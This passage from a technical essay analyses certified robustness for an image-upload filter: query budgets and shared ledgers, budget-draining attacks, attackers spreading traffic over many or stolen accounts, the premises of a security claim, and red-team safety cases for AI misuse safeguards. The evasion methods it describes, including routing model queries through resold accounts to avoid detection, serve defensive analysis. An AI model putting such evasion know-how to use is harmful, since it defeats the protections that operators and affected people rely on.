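Suppose the allowance is τ = 0.001 and the operator uses 1% of it to certify 10,000 prohibited pictures at α = 10⁻⁹. If Predict runs at α′ = 10⁻¹², the remaining 99% covers 990 million queries, or 99 days on a site with ten million uploads a day. At α′ = 10⁻¹³, the allowance lasts 990 days, but the winning label needs 86 of 100 votes instead of 85. The ledger counts every user's uploads, so the operator doesn't need to identify the attacker's.

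Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, tested a shared ledger in a simulation of purchases, not classifiers. Fifty software agents bought supplies for one company, which could tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable losses. Each agent had a limit of $50,000 per purchase and a rate limit. Partway through each run, a price alert gave all of them a reason to buy at once. With only the individual limits, the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average, although every purchase was within the rules. With a shared ledger that checked the remaining budget before each purchase, the company never exceeded its tolerance.

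Individual limits were enough for ten agents, but losses reached 9.7 times the tolerance with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000. A per-account rate limit fails in the same way, because an attacker can multiply the total number of queries by using more accounts.

Mohammadi also tried a circuit breaker, which stops all purchases once the recorded losses reach the tolerance. Total losses reached 1.03 times the tolerance when losses were recorded immediately, but 2.2 times when the recording delay was as long as the burst of buying. A photo site that tightens its filter after moderators discover a breach has the same problem, because the prohibited picture is already public.

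A ledger is reliable only if its charges are accurate. Mohammadi's ledger charged 52% of each purchase's value, which covered the unrecoverable loss in 95% of ordinary cases. When the price alert also made purchases harder to reverse, the average loss rose to 75% of the value, and the company exceeded its tolerance in 59% of runs while the ledger still showed it within budget. The photo site's charges come from a proof that allows for linked errors, but a faulty noise source could still push the true error rate far above the charge on every query without the balance showing a problem.

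Keeping the ledger requires very little computation. In Mohammadi's test on one machine, reserving and confirming a charge took 2.6 millionths of a second, compared with the 0.15 seconds Predict needs for a vote. That test left out permanent storage and coordination between machines, which a large site would need. Without coordination, two servers could read the same remaining allowance and each use it, pushing the total above τ. The operator can avoid checking a central ledger for every upload by giving each server its own share of the allowance in advance.

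The operator also has to decide what to do when the balance reaches zero. The site could hold new uploads for human review, or keep answering and withdraw the claim. Mohammadi's design allows a third option, in which someone with authority approves extra spending from a separate account that auditors can inspect. The photo site would then have to tell anyone relying on the claim that τ has gone up.

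### Draining a shared budget

If the filter stops answering when the query budget runs out, an attacker can shut down uploads by using it up. This takes no skill, because a harmless picture uses as much of the budget as an altered one. In Mohammadi's simulation, even routine purchases after the burst had to wait until the budget was renewed. Login limits have the same side effect, since anyone who knows a username can lock its owner out by entering wrong passwords. NIST suggests a test for bots before each attempt, or a wait that grows from 30 seconds to an hour as the account nears its limit.

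*Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) develops a more thorough remedy for a web standard that measures advertising. The standard gives a shop reports on how many buyers had seen its advertisement, without revealing who they were. Each browser keeps a privacy budget, which caps how much all these reports together can reveal about its user during a set period, and every report uses up some of that budget.

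Any website can request reports, and an attacker can register new domain names cheaply. In the experiments' default settings, each domain could use one unit of a browser's budget of eight. Without further protection, an attacker could therefore use up the budget by redirecting a visitor through eight domains after a single click. Honest shops would then receive empty reports.

Tholoniat and colleagues add three quotas to make the budget harder to drain. The first limits how much of the budget can go to reports about advertisements shown on any one site, and the second limits how much any one shop's site can trigger. The third allows each deliberate user action, such as a click, to bring at most two or three new domains into the accounting, so an attacker needs many clicks from real people, which are harder to get than domain names. Limiting the number of requests would not work well, because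 many honest requests use none of the budget, while a patient attacker can stay below any limit loose enough for honest sites.

They tested the quotas on advertising data from the company Criteo, with 1.4 million devices and an attacker in control of the ten busiest sites:

| Situation | Median error of honest measurements |
|---|---|
| No attack | 5.2% |
| Attack, shared budget without quotas | 48.5% |
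| Attack, with quotas | 5.5% |
| Attack, with quotas, by someone who knows every remaining quota | 28.6% |

The fourth attacker is a deliberate worst case because it can see the quotas stored in each browser, which a real attacker couldn't. Even this attacker did no better with 100 domains than with ten. The attack's success depended on real traffic, and the error fell from 29.0% to 10.9% when the attacker controlled the 41st to 50th busiest sites instead of the top ten. Quota size also affected the error. With a quota of half a unit for each advertising site, the error was 14.0% even without an attack, while a quota of five units let the ordinary attacker raise it to about 20%.

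The photo site can use the same idea by tying its budget to something an attacker can't easily produce in bulk, such as accounts with a long history. Suppose the ledger allows ten million queries a day. A thousand new accounts sending 60 queries a minute each would use all of them in less than three hours. If the operator reserves nine million for accounts more than a month old, the attacker can use up only the remaining million. That would take 17 minutes and shut out only other new users. Limiting each new account to 100 uploads a day would protect those users too, because the attacker's thousand accounts could then use only a tenth of that million. An attacker can still get around these limits by creating accounts more than a month in advance.

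The operator can also make the ledger too large to exhaust. A browser can't do this, because it can reduce the privacy loss from a report only by making the report less accurate. The filter can deduct a thousand times less per query by using a somewhat larger number of noisy copies or claiming a slightly smaller radius. If the deductions are small enough, the site's processors reach their capacity before the ledger runs out. An attacker can still flood the site with ordinary uploads until it slows down or stops responding, as MITRE's *Excessive Queries* describes for AI systems in general, but the site would have this problem even without a ledger.

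### Many accounts behind one attacker

ATLAS includes restricting queries among its recommended defences. The instruction reads "Limit the total number and rate of queries a user can perform" in *mitre atlas course of action*, a copy of the list kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. Such a limit slows anyone searching for a weakness by trial and error, but a security claim based on it depends on whether the site's operator can tell which accounts belong to the same user.

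MITRE, citing a report by Anthropic, describes commercial services that resell access to language models and spread their customers' traffic over many accounts and several cloud platforms. Because the traffic is mixed, the model provider has difficulty detecting and blocking the malicious part. Libon and colleagues relay a similar allegation from OpenAI that the Chinese developer DeepSeek sent queries through third-party routers to avoid detection.

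Some attackers use other people's accounts. MITRE's catalogue includes a case, discovered by the security firm Sysdig, in which criminals used stolen credentials to reach language models on cloud services and set up a system for selling that access. Sysdig estimated that the victim could face charges of up to $46,000 a day for a single model. A stolen account may have years of normal history, so a quota that favours old accounts would treat the thief as a trusted user. Providers can also look for suspicious sequences of queries, but attackers have evaded such detectors.

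A limit per account still makes an attack more expensive. With 100 uploads a day, one account can make 36,500 queries in a year, so an attacker would need about 864,000 accounts to reach 31.5 billion in that time. The operator can estimate what that many accounts would cost to buy or steal and decide whether anyone would pay it. This is a reasonable argument about likely attackers, but it gives an estimate of Q, not a maximum.

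For certified pictures, the operator can set Q from the site's total capacity instead of relying on that estimate. A developer who has only a measured failure rate for a language model does not have this option. If an attacker has a thousand accounts instead of one, the developer needs a thousand times as many harmless test answers to support the same claim.

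## A complete security claim, tested premise by premise

With a query budget taken from the site's capacity, the photo site's operator can write out the whole claim:

*Over one year, an attacker who makes at most 210 billion queries, and who changes a picture on the certified list by a distance of at most 0.5, gets the filter to answer "allowed" with probability at most 0.001.*

To support the claim, the operator runs Certify on 10,000 prohibited pictures, using 100,000 noisy copies of each and α = 10⁻⁸. A picture goes on the certified list only if its radius is at least 0.8, which requires about 94,920 votes for "prohibited", compared with 94,740 at the usual α. The filter then answers uploads with Predict, using 100 noisy copies of each and the usual threshold of 67 votes.

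The gap of 0.3 between the certified and claimed distances keeps prediction errors rare. At distance 0.5, at least Φ(0.3/0.5), or 72.6%, of all possible noisy copies still get the label "prohibited". The chance that 67 out of 100 get "allowed" is then at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. The operator divides the total of 0.001 as follows:

| Use | Share of τ | Bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates before launch | 0.0001 | 10,000 × 10⁻⁸ = 0.0001 |
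| Certificates during the year | 0.0001 | Up to 10,000 × 10⁻⁸ = 0.0001 |
| Predictions | 0.0008 | 210 billion × 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ ≈ 0.00004 |

Under the second row, the operator can add 10,000 pictures or replace the base classifier once. The site could answer 18 times as many queries before predictions exceeded their share. These calculations depend on seven premises, some much safer than others.

### The attacker's changes stay within 0.5

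An attacker can break this premise at will. Brightening every colour value of an ImageNet-sized picture by one step on the 0-to-255 scale moves the picture by 1.52, three times the claimed distance, and no viewer would notice. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) objects that the choice of such distance limits is "motivated by methods, rather than the problem itself".

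A system similar to the running example has the same difficulty. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim et al., 2026) presents DualShield, which protects perceptual hashes, the compact fingerprints platforms use to recognize new uploads of known images. DualShield adds noise to both the stored picture and the upload, compares their fingerprints many times and takes a majority vote. Its certificates cover alterations up to a size of about 0.3, but the attack tests used sizes of 40, 90 and 180, at least 130 times as large. Attackers who knew the whole system succeeded 0.09%, 4.6% and 30.8% of the time at these sizes, averaged over eight hashes. Against the unprotected hashes, they succeeded 98.6% of the time overall.

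DualShield therefore stopped most of the attacks far outside its certified distance, but a better attack might get through. Its certificates don't cover cropping or rotation either. For one hash, adding DualShield raised the share of cropped, rotated or otherwise transformed copies that escaped detection from 0.5% to 23.6%.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, defend distance limits by arguing that nobody can formally specify which changes leave a picture looking the same. A second model could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both models at once. That is a good reason to prove robustness within a distance. The operator should still treat the claim as covering only distances up to 0.5 and expect real attackers to go further.

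### The picture is on the certified list

Certify provides direct evidence for this premise, and an auditor can repeat the run, but many pictures may not be certified at the required radius. On ImageNet, the best sampled system described earlier certified 64.4% of pictures at a radius of 0.5 and 52.4% at 1.0. If the filter did equally well on prohibited pictures, between 5,240 and 6,440 of the operator's 10,000 would be certified at a radius of 0.8. An attacker with a copy of the model can find out which pictures were not certified at that radius and use those.

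The operator can send uploads that resemble the uncertified pictures to human moderators, but has to leave those pictures out of the claim. For pictures that the platform itself publishes, another option is DualShield, which alters each picture slightly before publication to make later matches more stable. This raised the average certified radius from 0.252 to 0.299. The platform can't do this to prohibited pictures already circulating elsewhere.

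The DualShield results also suggest an easy improvement, which is to use more noisy copies. Seven of the eight hashes had exactly the same average radius, 0.2993, probably because almost all the votes were unanimous. In that case, the number of copies limited the radius, and more copies would have certified a larger distance.

### Sampling errors stay within their shares

Two premises limit the total probability of error, to 0.0002 for certificates and 0.0008 for predictions. The union bound supports both limits without assuming that the errors are independent, and the limit for predictions holds even if the attacker adapts to earlier answers.

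Careless bookkeeping is the easiest way to break the certificate total. An employee might rerun Certify on the pictures that narrowly missed 0.8 and log only the successful runs. The software should count runs automatically and block any run that would exceed the share.

An error rate of 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ is too low to test by uploading pictures and waiting for a mistake, but the operator can test the predicted vote share from which it follows. If an altered picture at distance 0.5 gets clearly less than 72.6% of 100,000 fresh votes for "prohibited", something is wrong with its certificate or with the software.

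A deterministic method would make both premises unnecessary. In *CertPHash*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a perceptual hash to have certifiable robustness. They could certify for 100% of their test pictures that changing every colour value by up to eight steps would not let the picture escape detection, compared with 0.01% for a hash trained by ordinary adversarial training. They assume that an attacker has a limited number of queries, but the certificate would hold without that limit.

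However, a hash can also resist evasion by matching too many pictures. Sun and colleagues tested two versions of CertPHash, and one matched every pair of unrelated pictures under the settings they used. An upload filter built on that version with those settings would block everything, so the operator has to measure false alarms as well as certified distance.

### The noise is fresh and unpredictable

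The claim assumes that the server draws new noise after it receives each picture, and DualShield makes the same assumption. The code can show when the server draws the noise, but it is hard to tell from the output whether the noise is good, because a manipulated generator can pass standard tests.

The best protection is a cryptographic generator, which is designed so that nobody can feasibly predict its output without the secret seed. The operator should choose the seed and keep the generator separate from any software the model's supplier provides. A small risk of faulty code or a leaked seed remains, and τ includes no allowance for it.

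### The filter answers at most 210 billion queries

The limit comes from the capacity of a thousand 2019 processors. The site could exceed it without anyone deciding to change the claim, for example if a cloud service adds processors when traffic rises. A counter that stops the filter at 210 billion would prevent this but could cause an outage.

It is simpler to claim a slightly smaller distance. If the operator claims 0.45 instead of 0.5, the largest possible error per query falls about a thousandfold, so the same share of τ is enough for a site that receives about a thousand times as many queries. The operator then needs only a rough estimate of capacity to support the premise.

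### The deployed model is the certified one

Certificates belong to one base classifier with one noise level. If an engineer compresses the network to make it faster, the new network is a different base classifier and none of the old certificates apply to it, even if its accuracy is unchanged. The same is true if the site changes how it resizes pictures before adding noise. (The distance of 0.5 applies to the resized picture, because that is what the base classifier sees.)

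The server can compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the model and its settings with the one recorded at certification, and refuse to start if they differ. After a deliberate change, the operator has to certify all 10,000 pictures again. At 110 seconds per picture, this would take about 18 minutes on a thousand of the 2019 processors, so computing time is no reason to skip it.

### What a rate limit adds

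Of the seven premises, a rate limit directly supports only the two about predictions and the number of queries. Even there, the small error per query does most of the work. Three attackers show what happens inside and outside the claim:

| Attacker | Listed picture, changed by up to 0.5 | Outside the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Retries one picture | At most 0.00004, even with the site's whole capacity | Up to 4% per upload at distance 0.9 |
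| Submits many pictures | The same total, plus the risk of a false certificate | Unlisted pictures pass whenever the filter mislabels them |
| Works offline | At most 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ for each later upload | One upload may be enough |

Limiting the first attacker to 100 uploads a day would reduce the prediction risk for the year from 0.00004 to about eight in a trillion, a reduction the operator hardly needs. But at distance 0.9 from a picture certified at exactly 0.8, the least favourable base classifier lets about one upload in 25 through, so an attacker under the same limit would probably succeed on the first day.

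The number of prohibited pictures the second attacker can expect to publish is proportional to the number of uploads the limit allows. If the filter mislabels 1% of unlisted prohibited pictures, someone with 100 of them can expect to publish one. A limit of ten uploads a day would spread those attempts over ten days, which may give moderators time to notice.

A query limit hardly affects the third attacker, who searches on a copy of the model. That search gains nothing within the scope of the claim, and it needs no uploads to look for attacks outside that scope. In Sun and colleagues' tests, attacks on unprotected hashes succeeded 98.6% of the time with full knowledge of the model and 20.6% of the time without access to its internals, which gives an idea of how much knowing the model helps.

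Limiting queries helps against attackers who have to learn from the system's answers. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) tested three widely used image-matching systems and found them notably robust to such attackers, given realistic limits on queries and visible distortion. But Yang and colleagues cite several studies that evaded the same systems. The results depend heavily on what the attacker is allowed to do, so an operator can't derive a general bound from them.

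### The case against relying on certificates

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure. They first point out that attacked inputs can have certificates too, as *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) showed with heavily altered inputs. In their view, only the absence of a certificate is reliable information to act on.

Mangal and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to imply the opposite. If a model answers only when a certificate check succeeds, none of the inputs it answers are adversarial examples. But the theorem assumes that the attacker's change is no larger than the certified distance. Cullen and colleagues agree that the label can't change under that assumption, though it may have been wrong from the start. That possibility matters little for the photo site's list, because people have already confirmed that the pictures are prohibited.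 It matters much more for a site that certifies uploads on arrival and never sees the originals.

Another complaint is that certificates give attackers information. In an earlier paper from the same group, *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that access to certificates helps attackers find smaller successful alterations, and they recommended keeping certificates confidential. Those alterations still lie outside the certified radius, so the photo site's claim doesn't depend on secrecy. But uploaders don't need to see the radii, and hiding them may slow an attacker who has no copy of the model.

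Cullen and colleagues also point out that an attacker needn't measure distance the way the certificate does. A certificate of ℓ2 radius r covers an attacker who can change all d colour values in a picture only if each change is at most r/√d. For an ImageNet-sized picture and r = 0.5, that limit is about a third of the smallest change a file can store. Mangal and colleagues reply that methods for one kind of distance can be a foundation for others. Researchers have certified robustness to rotation, for instance, by limiting the angle instead of the pixel changes. The photo site could add such certificates, but each would cover only its own kind of change, and any that relied on sampling would need its own share of τ.

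A related disagreement is whether a guarantee around individual inputs implies anything about a model as a whole. Mangal and colleagues prove that, if inputs of different true classes are at least twice the certified distance apart, the share of inputs a model both labels correctly and certifies is a lower limit on its accuracy under any attack within that distance. This answers the question for attackers who must work with randomly chosen pictures. On the photo site, the attacker chooses the picture and will prefer one without a certificate.

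The criticism of testing and software is harder to answer with a theorem. Cullen and colleagues note that standard research datasets may not resemble the data a user cares about, and that most certification code is far from ready for deployment. They recommend learning from OpenDP, an open-source privacy software project that checks proofs as well as code. The photo site avoids the dataset problem by certifying the pictures it wants to protect. But it needs audited code for Certify, Predict and the noise generator, and the verified certifiers described earlier are for deterministic methods. Mangal and colleagues consider smoothing too slow for certifying inputs as they arrive, and prefer networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant.

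The last argument concerns false confidence. Cullen and colleagues consider two replies. One is that partial protection is better than none, and they answer that complacency could cancel the benefit. The other is that certificates are still tools for specialists, and they answer that managers without technical training will read the claims too. They rely mainly on an analogy with privacy guarantees, which can turn into advertising, and they call for research on how users understand certificates. The danger is plausible, but nobody has measured how often operators drop other defences because of a certificate. Stating a claim's list, distance and query budget should reduce the danger, especially alongside a warning that brightening a picture by one step puts it outside the claim.

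### Doubt about the argument itself

The operator could tighten the error levels until the proved total was 10⁻⁹, at little extra cost. Whether anyone should believe such a number is a separate question. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied it for catastrophes such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. They point out that a risk calculation gives the probability of an event only on the assumption that the argument is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

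P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

In their example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand, the overall risk is about one in a million.

For the photo site, let X be a successful attack within the claimed distance. Suppose there is a 1% chance that some other premise fails, for instance because the noise generator is faulty. Suppose also that an attacker would then succeed within the year with probability 10%. With a proved total of 10⁻⁹, the overall probability is

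0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001,

a million times the proved figure. Stricter error levels barely help:

| Proved total | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.199% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.101% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.100% |

The 1% and the 10% are guesses, but the conclusion doesn't depend on their exact values. Believing the 10⁻⁹ figure would require being about as sure of every premise and every line of code as of the statistics. If each of the seven premises had a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 7%.

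Ord and colleagues separate errors of theory, model and calculation. The theory is the smoothing theorem, which several groups have proved in different versions. The model includes the assumption that computers handle exact numbers, and the calculation is whatever the code does. If the theory, model and calculation were sound with probabilities of 0.9999, 0.99 and 0.999 respectively, the whole argument would be sound with probability 0.989. The model's figure deserves the most attention because Cohen and colleagues published their procedures in 2019, but Voráček and Hein showed only in 2022 that rounding could produce badly wrong certificates.

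Such delays are common. Ord and colleagues describe an accelerator that ran for five years on a flawed safety argument before two researchers noticed and corrected it. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in roughly 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and transcription.

One objection is that this kind of argument undermines every calculation, including its own. Ord and colleagues accept that they may be wrong, but show that this changes little. Even if there is a 90% chance that the report's figure of one in a billion is right, a 10% chance that the correct figure is one in a million puts the combined estimate at about one in ten million. They also say that the correction matters mainly when the stakes are very high. For a photo site, an overall risk near 0.1% may be acceptable, and the operator can say so without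 quoting 10⁻⁹.

The operator can lower the overall risk faster by reducing the second term of the formula. Independent checks help, such as having a second team write its own version of Certify and compare the results. Adding a separate defence also helps. If a different matching system would catch 80% of the attacks that exploit a fault in the filter, the second term falls from 0.001 to 0.0002.

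The operator doesn't need a tight rate limit to control sampling error, but one is still useful because it restricts the damage when a premise fails. Suppose a fault in the noise raises the chance of error per query from 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ to one in a million. An attacker with the site's whole capacity would then be certain to succeed within the year. With one account and 100 uploads a day, the same attacker would have a 3.6% chance.

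### Safety cases for misuse safeguards

Developers of AI assistants face a similar problem but have no theorem to start from. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. An inability case is meant to show that the model can't do the dangerous thing, and a control case that safeguards prevent people from using the model to do it.

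*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works out a control case for a hypothetical assistant. Its main claim is that the safeguarded assistant does not increase expected large-scale harm above a threshold. The evidence comes from a red team, a group paid to get past the safeguards. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many each tester gets the assistant to fulfil and how long it takes.

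This measurement counts each account ban as added time. Banning the testers would slow the experiment, so the software only tells them when it would have banned them and adds a delay to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If that took three days and a tester had received five bans, the developer would add 15 days to the tester's score.

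The developer then uses these times to estimate risk. Suppose someone planning harm would need ten days to make a certain number of requests with an unprotected assistant, and the safeguards add 30 days. In the model used by Clymer and colleagues, that person's chance of success after 40 days with the protected assistant equals the chance after ten days with the unprotected one. The developer combines this curve with estimates of how many people try each year, how long they are willing to persist and how much harm a success would cause. The developer then subtracts the risk without any assistant, which leaves the harm the assistant adds.

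The two kinds of argument treat the same facts very differently:

| | Upload filter | Misuse safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | A maximum number, multiplied by a proved error rate | Working time, measured with a red team |
| Account bans | Not part of the proof | Days added to the attacker's work |
| Delay | Doesn't change the risk per query | Discourages attackers and gives the developer time to respond |
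| New attack methods | Covered within the certified distance | Continued testing and a promise to respond |
| Result | Probability of at least one failure | Expected harm per year |

Because a new attack can invalidate old measurements, Clymer and colleagues have the red team keep searching for attacks after launch. The developer promises to correct the deployment within a month of seeing the risk rise towards the threshold, restricting access if necessary. Clymer and colleagues tested this deadline by simulating the sudden public release of a method that defeats all the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a month was fast enough.

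Much of this depends on experts' judgement of whether the requests are representative, whether the testers are at least as capable as real attackers, and how long those attackers would persist. Clymer and colleagues call their risk calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also warn that such a case is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm, or when the harm comes faster than the developer can react.

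The photo site is in that position, because a single "allowed" publishes the picture. A measured delay can't replace the certificate within distance 0.5. The certificate doesn't cover changes beyond that distance, so the operator could use the method there and pay a red team to get listed pictures past the filter with any change that viewers wouldn't notice. If the testers needed 20 days on average and moderators usually removed such pictures within an hour, management would learn something useful about the most likely attacks. The operator would have to report those times separately from the 0.001, because they depend on the testers' skill.
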